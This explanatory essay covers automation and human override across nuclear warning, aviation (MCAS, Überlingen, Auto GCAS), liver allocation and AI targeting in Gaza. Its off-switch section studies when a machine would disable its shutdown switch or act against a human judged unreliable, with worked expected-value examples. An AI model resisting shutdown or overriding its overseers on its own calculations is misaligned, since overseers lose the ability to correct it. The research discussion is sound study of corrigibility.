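Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov is presumably the kind of person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected this agreement with a provision then before Congress, which became Section 1638 of the annual defence act. The section, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY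 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. It also protects the checks that confirm an order is genuine.

Both rules cover the decision to launch but not the warnings that inform it. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, confirms that the section allows AI in early warning. A president could therefore take a positive human action based on an assessment made only by an AI system.

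AI could help screen out false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor. Such checks might have caught the 1983 false alarm, which sunlight caused. They would probably have helped less in 1979, when the false data were designed to look real. Agahi also warns that AI may correctly detect a launch but lack the political context to judge whether it is a threat. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues for keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether, because engineers cannot give adequate assurance that it is safe. AI can also mislead people before any missile warning, as it did in 2026 when a false intelligence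 report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

Governments added several commitments in 2026, most of them vague. In September China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it requires less than the Lima statement, since an officer who merely passes on a machine's recommendation would count as involved. Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep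 humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

At the same summit, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, as published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that it set no timetable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for a new round of safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons, because AI is already being integrated into these weapons systems.

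## Aircraft systems that overrule pilots, and pilots who overrule them

The officers who caught false missile warnings had a few minutes to check them against a second source. A pilot near the ground may have only seconds, so the people who design aircraft and write the rules for flying them must decide in advance whether the software or the crew prevails. They have sometimes given the software too much authority and sometimes too little. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts, and 346 people died. In 2002, a crew over southern Germany disobeyed a correct automatic instruction to climb, and 71 people died.

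### What MCAS was for

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and tests showed that they changed how the aircraft handled at a steep angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Regulations did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. It therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how MCAS worked and how it failed.

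MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor reported a steep angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control wheels, which move the stabiliser electrically, or with two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

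In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6° at a time. Flight tests showed that it needed more at low speed, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°. The stabiliser can travel only 4.2° in that direction, so two uncorrected activations would take it all the way:

2 × 2.5° = 5.0°, which is more than 4.2°

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. As with the interlocks missing from the Therac-25, this removed a physical safeguard and left more to the software.

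### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor of a Lion Air MAX. The new one read 21° too high, most likely because a workshop in Florida had calibrated it badly. The installation test should have revealed this, but the photographs the engineer supplied as proof of the test showed a different aircraft.

That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the captain used the cutout switches. The crew then trimmed by hand and landed safely. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped by warning the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned neither the switches nor the stall warning that had shaken his control column throughout the flight, so the next crew did not know what to expect.

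Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with the same sensor. After the crew retracted the flaps, KNKT's timeline shows the same cycle again and again:

1. The sensor reports a steep angle, and MCAS pushes the nose down.
2. The captain presses his trim switch, which stops MCAS and brings the nose back up.
3. He releases the switch. Five seconds later MCAS is ready to act again, and because the sensor still reports a steep angle, it does.

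This happened 21 times in just over five minutes, and the captain corrected it each time while the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, because the bad sensor had also set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The captain then handed him the controls without telling him how much he had been trimming. The first officer pressed the trim switch too briefly, and in less than a minute the system pushed the nose down four more times, moving the stabiliser from 5.4 units on its scale to 0.3, where zero is fully nose-down. By the end, holding the nose up took more than 100 pounds of force on the column, against a regulatory limit of 75. All 189 people on board died.

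Neither pilot could have learned about MCAS from the manual. In 2016 Boeing had proposed leaving the system out of it, arguing that MCAS worked in the background and that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal flight, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed. A message that the two sensors disagreed would also have helped, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had bought.

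### Why Boeing expected pilots to cope

Boeing classed an unintended activation as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not have to analyse the possible causes in detail. It assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Its pilots tested an unwanted movement of 0.6° in the simulator, but never one of 2.5°, and the tests did not include the false warnings that a faulty sensor would cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected a pilot to correct each one completely before the next.

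The assumption about speed was partly right, because the captain of Flight 610 pulled on the column within two seconds of the first push. But pulling no longer stopped the stabiliser, and he did not use the trim switch until MCAS had been running for ten seconds and had moved the stabiliser 2.3°. If he had used the switch after three seconds, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser about 0.8°.

KNKT also criticised the use of a single sensor. A "major" failure is acceptable once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million, and meeting that stricter limit usually requires two sensors. The MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors per aircraft, so one failure gave a rate of one per million sensor hours, which met only the "major" limit. An estimate from one failure is very rough. Over 17 years, the whole 737 fleet had recorded 25 stall warnings around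 take-off, mostly because of these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. The sensor was therefore fairly reliable, and Boeing's more serious mistake was misjudging what pilots would be able to do once it failed.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302 and the redesign

On 10 March 2019 another MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor began giving false readings ten seconds after the nose lifted. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how the engines stayed at take-off thrust and the crew found it harder and eventually impossible to oppose MCAS. All 157 people on board died, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months.

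Investigators disagreed about how much the crew was to blame. Ethiopia's final report, summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, named MCAS's repeated commands as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, replied that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. It added that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane and that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the crash. The NTSB also complained that Ethiopia had published the report without letting the agency review the final text, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023).

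The crew did follow part of the procedure. Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 2019 records that they used the cutout switches but could not trim by hand. The electric trim later moved again, which suggests they had reconnected the motor, and MCAS then pushed the nose down for the last time. They might have survived if they had reduced thrust early. But regulations require that pilots can counter such a failure without exceptional skill, as KNKT pointed out after the first crash, and two of the three crews that faced it lost their aircraft.

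In a 2019 statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing described a redesigned MCAS that turns on only if both sensors agree, responds to a false reading only once, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. When the two sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, so MCAS stays off and leaves control to the pilots. If the steep angle is real, they must then respond without its help.

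### The collision at Überlingen

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of ground control. If two aircraft are about to collide, their units coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

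| Time | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller says to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS says "climb", but the crew starts to descend | TCAS says "descend", and the captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS says to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS says to climb faster | |
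| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

A copilot with no duties on that flight, sitting behind the Tupolev's captain, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The senior pilot answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

The controller knew less than the crew had reason to think. He was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, and he did not know that maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by telephone. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

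The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Either source of instructions might have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. With both following the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,110 feet below it (36,000 − 34,890). If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. A pilot who weighs the two instructions on their merits can still choose badly, because the right choice depends on what the other crew is doing, and only TCAS coordinates the two aircraft.

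The rules had not made clear whether TCAS or air traffic control took priority. The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions. American rules already put TCAS first, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. The case study also describes a near-collision in similar circumstances 17 months earlier, involving two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people between them.

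Three months after the accident, the BFU urged the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 the BFU asked for an explicit ban on manoeuvring in the direction opposite to TCAS's instruction. ICAO's procedures now contain both rules. They also say that a controller who learns that a crew is responding to TCAS must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

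### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

On American F-16s, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take over the controls without anyone's permission and pull the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths result from flying a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when pilots black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target.

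The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions before the end of that year, and the system saved two others within its first four months, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. A later count in The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save ten people over the F-16's remaining life, according to DefenceTalk.

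These figures come from the system's developers and users, who also decide what counts as a save. But some cases leave little doubt. Popular Science described two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and would almost certainly have died without the system. Both were unable to make any decision, so the software was not overruling their judgment.

Auto GCAS also takes over much less than MCAS did. Air Combat Command's design rules allow it to act only when an aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. Pilots know the system is there and, according to Defence Blog, can override it.

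### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, uses a simple model to show when a machine should let a person stop it. The model's robot aims only to benefit a particular human, but is not certain what would do so. It can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, so that the human can stop it.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and that stopping is worth nothing. The average results are:

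- Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Deferring to a human who errs with probability p in either direction: 0.9 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.1 × p × 20 = 9 − 11p

Deferring is worse than acting when 9 − 11p is less than 7, or when p exceeds 2/11 (about 18%). Above that threshold, the human's veto does more harm than good on average, as Moor suspected when he rejected a universal right to override.

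Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch, and it loses by doing so whenever it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Waiting for the human's decision helps because that decision contains information about whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never help.

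A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − p) from deferring to a human, where p is the chance that the human wrongly stops it. It will therefore defer only to someone who never errs. This is sometimes appropriate, as in the paper's example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But designers cannot simply make a machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that is unsure of everything is of little use.

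The numerical example uses the same error rate for both mistakes, whereas in the paper's own model people err less when more is at stake. The probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means poorer judgement. With β = 5, she would wrongly stop 12% of the good actions but allow only 2% of the bad ones, and deferring would yield about 7.9. This suits a person with time to think. On Flight 610 the stakes were as high as they could be, and alarms and competing tasks made the crew's judgement worse.

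If the pilot is unconscious, the result is 0 with a human in the loop, who must approve the system's action, and 7 with a human on the loop, who can override it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps the pilot on the loop.

### When the machine's own probabilities are wrong

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's initial beliefs match the true odds, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a standard game in which the action's value is drawn from a given probability distribution. This version makes the robot's problem easier to analyse, but it still does not cover a case like MCAS, where a false reading made a harmful action look necessary.

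Suppose that a broken sensor has reversed the odds, so that the action is really worth +10 with probability 0.1 and −20 with probability 0.9, and that the human errs a quarter of the time. The machine still uses the old odds:

| | What the machine calculates | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 7 | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 |
| Defer (p = 0.25) | 9 − 11 × 0.25 = 6.25 | 0.1 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.25 × 20 = −3.75 |

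The machine correctly calculates that this person is too unreliable to defer to, so it acts and causes a disaster that she would usually have prevented. It would have deferred to her if it had allowed for a broken sensor. If q is the probability that the odds are reversed, acting is worth 7 − 24q and deferring is worth 6.25 − 10q, so deferring is better once q exceeds about 5%.

Sensors fail far less often than that, but a reading of a dangerous angle may well be more likely to be false than true, because airline pilots hardly ever fly at such angles. A missile warning on a quiet night is probably a false alarm for the same reason. The original MCAS made no allowance for false readings and acted on one sensor's reading, although a second sensor on the same aircraft contradicted it.

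Designers also influence the human's error rate. Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS but left it out of their manual, which made them more likely to err. The bad sensor misled both the pilots and the software, triggering false warnings in the cockpit while it activated MCAS. The game, however, treats the human's mistakes as separate from the machine's.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to imperfect humans. The human signals her preferences, and the robot estimates from the signal what she wants. The robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational. Otherwise, it keeps the switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may still disable it. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on learning models that ignore uncertainty.

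Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). If programmers make a mistake in the robot's description of what people might want, the robot can be uncertain about their wishes, as the framework intends, and still have no reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued that shutdown should rely on as few assumptions as possible, for instance on one small component that engineers have verified rather than on all the robot's beliefs. The cutout switches on the first Lion Air flight worked much like this. They disconnected the motor regardless of what MCAS had calculated, but the captain had to work out for himself, over the course of 12 activations, that he needed them.

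## The formula that ranks patients for donor livers in the United Kingdom

MCAS acted on a false reading, but a formula can also do harm with accurate readings if it counts the wrong thing, as the invented ambulance program did. British patients and doctors have accused the Transplant Benefit Score of this fault. Since March 2018, the score has determined who is offered many donor livers first in the United Kingdom. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, counted 781 people on the waiting list at the end of March 2025, and some patients die every year before a suitable liver arrives.

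### From the sickest patient to the greatest gain

Before 2018, the local transplant centre usually got the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. Most centres measured sickness with a simple score based on a few blood tests. Most other countries have also traditionally ranked patients by urgency, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*.

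In 2013 a working group began looking for a rule that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined it. The launch slides, NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, show how four rules performed in a simulation with 1,287 registrations and 629 donors from 2013:

| Who gets the liver | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Total expected years of life |
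|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need: the patient who would die soonest without it | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility: the patient who would live longest with it | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit: the patient who would gain the most time | 48 | 5,262 |

The group recommended the benefit rule. In the simulation, it saved no more lives than ranking by need and added only 75 years of life across all the patients, about 1.4%.

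The rule in use defines a patient's score as utility minus need. In words, it is the time the patient can expect to live over the next five years with this particular liver, minus the time they can expect to live over the same five years without a transplant. In symbols:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

S₁(t) is the patient's chance of being alive, with the new liver still working, t years after the operation. S₀(t) is the chance of being alive after t years without a transplant. Each integral is the area under a survival curve, which equals the expected time alive during the period.

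Statisticians estimated the curves from past patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score*, a 2021 methods paper, explains that the first version drew on 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012 and on 3,484 transplants from the same years. Each prediction starts with a curve B(t) for an average patient and adjusts it by the individual's relative risk r:

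S(t) = B(t)^r

If 80% of average patients survive a year, someone with twice their risk has a predicted chance of 0.8² = 64%.

The waiting-list curve is harder to estimate, because hospitals used to transplant the sickest patients first. Those people left the waiting-list records just when they were most likely to die, which made waiting look safer than it was. To compensate, the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list.

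The current rules, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), list 16 facts about the patient that go into the score, including age, blood results, type of liver disease and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. Another six describe the donor, such as age and cause of death. When an adult donor's brain has died, the liver goes through these steps:

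1. Higher-priority groups get the first chance to accept it. They include super-urgent patients and those with hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer.
2. If they don't take it, a random draw sends it to the main list 90% of the time. Otherwise it goes to a list of patients with less common conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time.
3. On the main list, the computer leaves out anyone with an incompatible blood group or a weight more than 20 kg from the donor's, and ranks everyone else by score, to five decimal places.
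4. The top patient's transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. If it declines, the offer passes to the next patient.

A surgeon can refuse a liver on behalf of the top-ranked patient but can't give it to another patient on the ward who seems to need it more. Doctors have more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because those go to a transplant centre, which chooses the recipient.

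### Counting five years or twenty

The five-year limit looks like a technical detail, but it can reverse the ranking. In this invented example, patient A is 60 and patient B is 25:

| | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, over 5 years | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B, over 5 years | 3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| A, over 20 years | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| B, over 20 years | 4 | 16 | 12 |

Over five years, A gains more and gets the liver, although over twenty years B would gain four more years of life than A. No improvement in surgery could change the five-year result, because even if a transplant guaranteed that B would survive all five years, B would gain only 5 − 3 = 2 years.

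Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, also point out that the score mostly ranks people by how soon they would die without a transplant. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival within the limit is about 4.5 years for most groups. If the first half of the subtraction is nearly the same for everyone, the second half determines the order. The nearly equal results of the need and benefit rules in the simulation were an early sign of this.

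A 2024 modelling study by Antony Attia and colleagues, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, measured how a patient's age affects their ranking. They applied the formula to synthetic data and to the ages and blood results of patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed over about two decades. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were about equally ill by standard measures. The formula predicted that both groups would live roughly 1,600 days after a transplant, out of a possible 1,826. Without a transplant, it predicted about 260 days for the older group and about 860 for the younger group. Older patients' scores were therefore nearly twice as high. Some older patients whose disease was too mild to qualify for the waiting list would have outranked many severely ill younger patients.

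These predictions show how the formula ranks people, not who would really have benefited more. Data on actual patients give younger adults a less clear advantage than the invented example does. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with patients who did not. The difference in life expectancy was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years from 70 upwards. The measure it used stops counting at a fixed point, which hides some of the gain for the youngest, though a longer horizon would not necessarily put them first. The two groups of patients may also have differed in other ways.

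A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It warned that the limit would undervalue transplants for younger people, and that young adults, unlike children, would have to compete directly with everyone else. Narayanan and colleagues report that the developers chose five years because they had ready access to data for that period but not for longer.

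That reason was weaker by 2021. The statisticians refitted the post-transplant curve to operations dating back to 2006, some of which were by then almost 15 years old, but they still stopped at five years. The cap was easier to justify for the waiting-list curve. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so the statisticians already had to estimate the later part of that curve using other registries and clinical knowledge, and a 20-year forecast of life without a transplant would be largely guesswork. But the cap gives the later years no value at all, which is probably less accurate than a rough estimate.

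### Cancer patients who seemed safer than everyone else

Some of the formula's other faults were plain mistakes. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, that the formula predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival on the list counts as less need, which lowers a patient's score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score.

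The likely cause was that the statisticians had fitted separate models to the two groups without constraining them to agree. The waiting-list model for cancer patients was based on 660 people, and the one for everyone else on 3,859. Narayanan and colleagues note that each model's numbers could look reasonable on their own, so the absurdity appeared only when someone ran the same patient's data through both.

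A default setting may have widened the gap. The models included the year each patient joined the list, and the formula treated new patients as if they had joined in the earliest year of the data. For people without cancer, this was 2006, the year with the highest risk of death in their records. For people with cancer, it was 2009, when the estimated risk was well under half that of 2011, although the yearly cancer figures were very uncertain.

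The scheme's monitoring committee noticed that few cancer patients were getting offers, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which sets policy for the scheme, agreed to set up a working group. The corrected estimates, based on newer data, took effect in October 2022, but the analysis behind them contained another odd result. Among patients without cancer, inpatients appeared to have only 55% of the risk of death of similar people at home. If the formula applied that result directly, going into hospital would move a patient down the ranking.

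Narayanan and colleagues describe an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care and saved them. The waiting-list model may have underestimated the risk to inpatients for a similar reason, if surgeons gave livers to the sickest before they could die. The scheme's managers set inpatient status to zero in that model in May 2023, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

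### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The health service's main defence is that the scheme saves lives. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared national records from before and after the scheme began. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, patients survived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after transplants did not get worse. The first two changes were very unlikely to be due to chance.

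This is good evidence for the scheme as a whole, but not for the five-year benefit score in particular. The score was introduced at the same time as a national list, which let very sick patients receive livers from other regions. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list and a better measure of need produced the improvement. The 2013 simulation is consistent with this, since ranking by need alone prevented just as many deaths.

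The scheme's longer record is also less impressive than its first two years. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In yearly groups since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic temporarily closed several centres, so the worse years may be weak evidence about the formula. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported 69 deaths on the list in a single year and found that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that the system was saving lives and that difficult decisions had to be made.

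A longer wait can be fair to a younger patient, who may be better able to survive it. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages after the scheme began. That is a success if everyone should have the same chance of living until a liver arrives, but it may be a failure if livers should go where they add the most years of life. Adding years of life was one of the scheme's stated aims.

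Neither standard accounts for patients' quality of life while they wait. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the list but asked the health service to include quality of life in the ranking. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, had been too ill to work or do more than nap on the sofa. Others described thoughts of suicide, or constant itching that made sleep almost impossible. The score counts a year spent waiting in this condition as a year of survival, which lowers the patient's priority for a liver.

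### When cost stood in for illness

The best-known case of a health algorithm with the wrong target is a commercial program in the United States that selected patients with complex needs for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The program's designers wanted to find the sickest people, but they trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

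Cost is an imperfect proxy for illness. Sick people need more treatment, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program did not use race as an input, but it predicted these costs accurately for both groups, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified people for the extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

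Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The original program did not use race as an input, so deleting it could not have fixed the problem. The liver formula does use age, but removing it would not lengthen the five-year horizon. In both cases the main problem is the quantity that the designers chose to predict.

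Hardly anyone would argue that patients deserve less help because their hospital has spent less on them in the past, so once the researchers exposed the mistake, the remedy was mostly a technical matter of finding a better proxy. A better proxy would resolve less of the dispute over the liver formula, because people who fully understand the formula can still disagree about whether a 25-year-old should come before a 60-year-old.

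### Mistakes and choices

The liver scheme had one ordinary software fault. In September 2019, an update to the kidney scheme accidentally included an untested change that altered how many patients appeared in the liver ranking. Staff removed it eight days later. The cancer and inpatient results came from people's statistical mistakes, and nobody defended them as policy.

The treatment of age is harder to classify. A committee openly chose to value both lives saved and years gained, which is how Moor thought people should set their basic priorities. But the five-year limit came from the available data, and it determined how much weight the years gained would carry. For every patient on the main list, the formula gives a year of life less value if it comes after the fifth, a rule that appears nowhere in the policy. The committee had been warned of the risk in 2015, so it was at least choosing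 to accept it when it launched the scheme.

Doctors' private judgement also contains choices about age, but these are much harder to find because nobody can test a surgeon's judgement on 1,800 patients and compare the answers. Because researchers could reproduce the liver formula, a group including the surgeon Ewen Harrison built a public web calculator for it. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, used the calculator to see how her age affected her score.

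Narayanan and colleagues summarise a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2023 that centred on Meredith's story. She had learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She found that no doctor could override the score and she had no way to appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. Attia's results support a weaker claim, that many younger patients had to be much sicker than older ones.

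Meredith's experience shows that publishing what goes into a formula does little for patients if nobody will explain the result or act on a complaint. Under the old system, a doctor who saw that a ranking was absurd could ignore it that night. Correcting the formula for cancer patients took almost three years from the decision to set up a working group. But the correction then applied to every centre in the country, whereas one doctor's good decision would have helped one patient and left no record for others to learn from.

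The health service began a formal review of the scheme in 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease PSC, described the draft review's main recommendations in its response, *NLOS*. The draft recommended that the new score be based on need, including measures beyond the risk of death, and not use age without adjustment. It also recommended giving patients a way to appeal and a public tool for calculating their scores. The charity complained that changes agreed by the scheme's advisers had still not been made after more than five years.

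In the *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025), the organisation's medical director for transplantation announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of putting it into practice. Rowe had helped write the *Lancet* letter about cancer patients. The rules that took effect on 3 October 2025 still rank patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. PSC Support wants doctors to keep choosing who gets the livers that the formula doesn't allocate until the new formula has proved fair, because that discretion has been a lifeline for some patients the score ranks low.

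## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Nobody outside the armed forces can reproduce the programs that propose military targets and test them on invented cases, as researchers could with the liver formula. Most public information about these programs therefore comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly spent a few seconds reviewing each person a program had marked as a militant before approving an attack. In Iran, the US military destroyed a primary school after targeting software recommended the site, which the military's records still listed as part of a naval base.

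### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described a program called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender learned from records of known militants and gave higher scores to people who shared their traits, such as belonging to the same messaging group or often changing phones. Officers chose the score above which someone became a target, and lowering it produced more targets. Early in the war, the list of targets reached about 37,000 names.

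The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then let staff adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. The other 10% had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. Some were police officers or rescue workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants, and some shared a militant's name.

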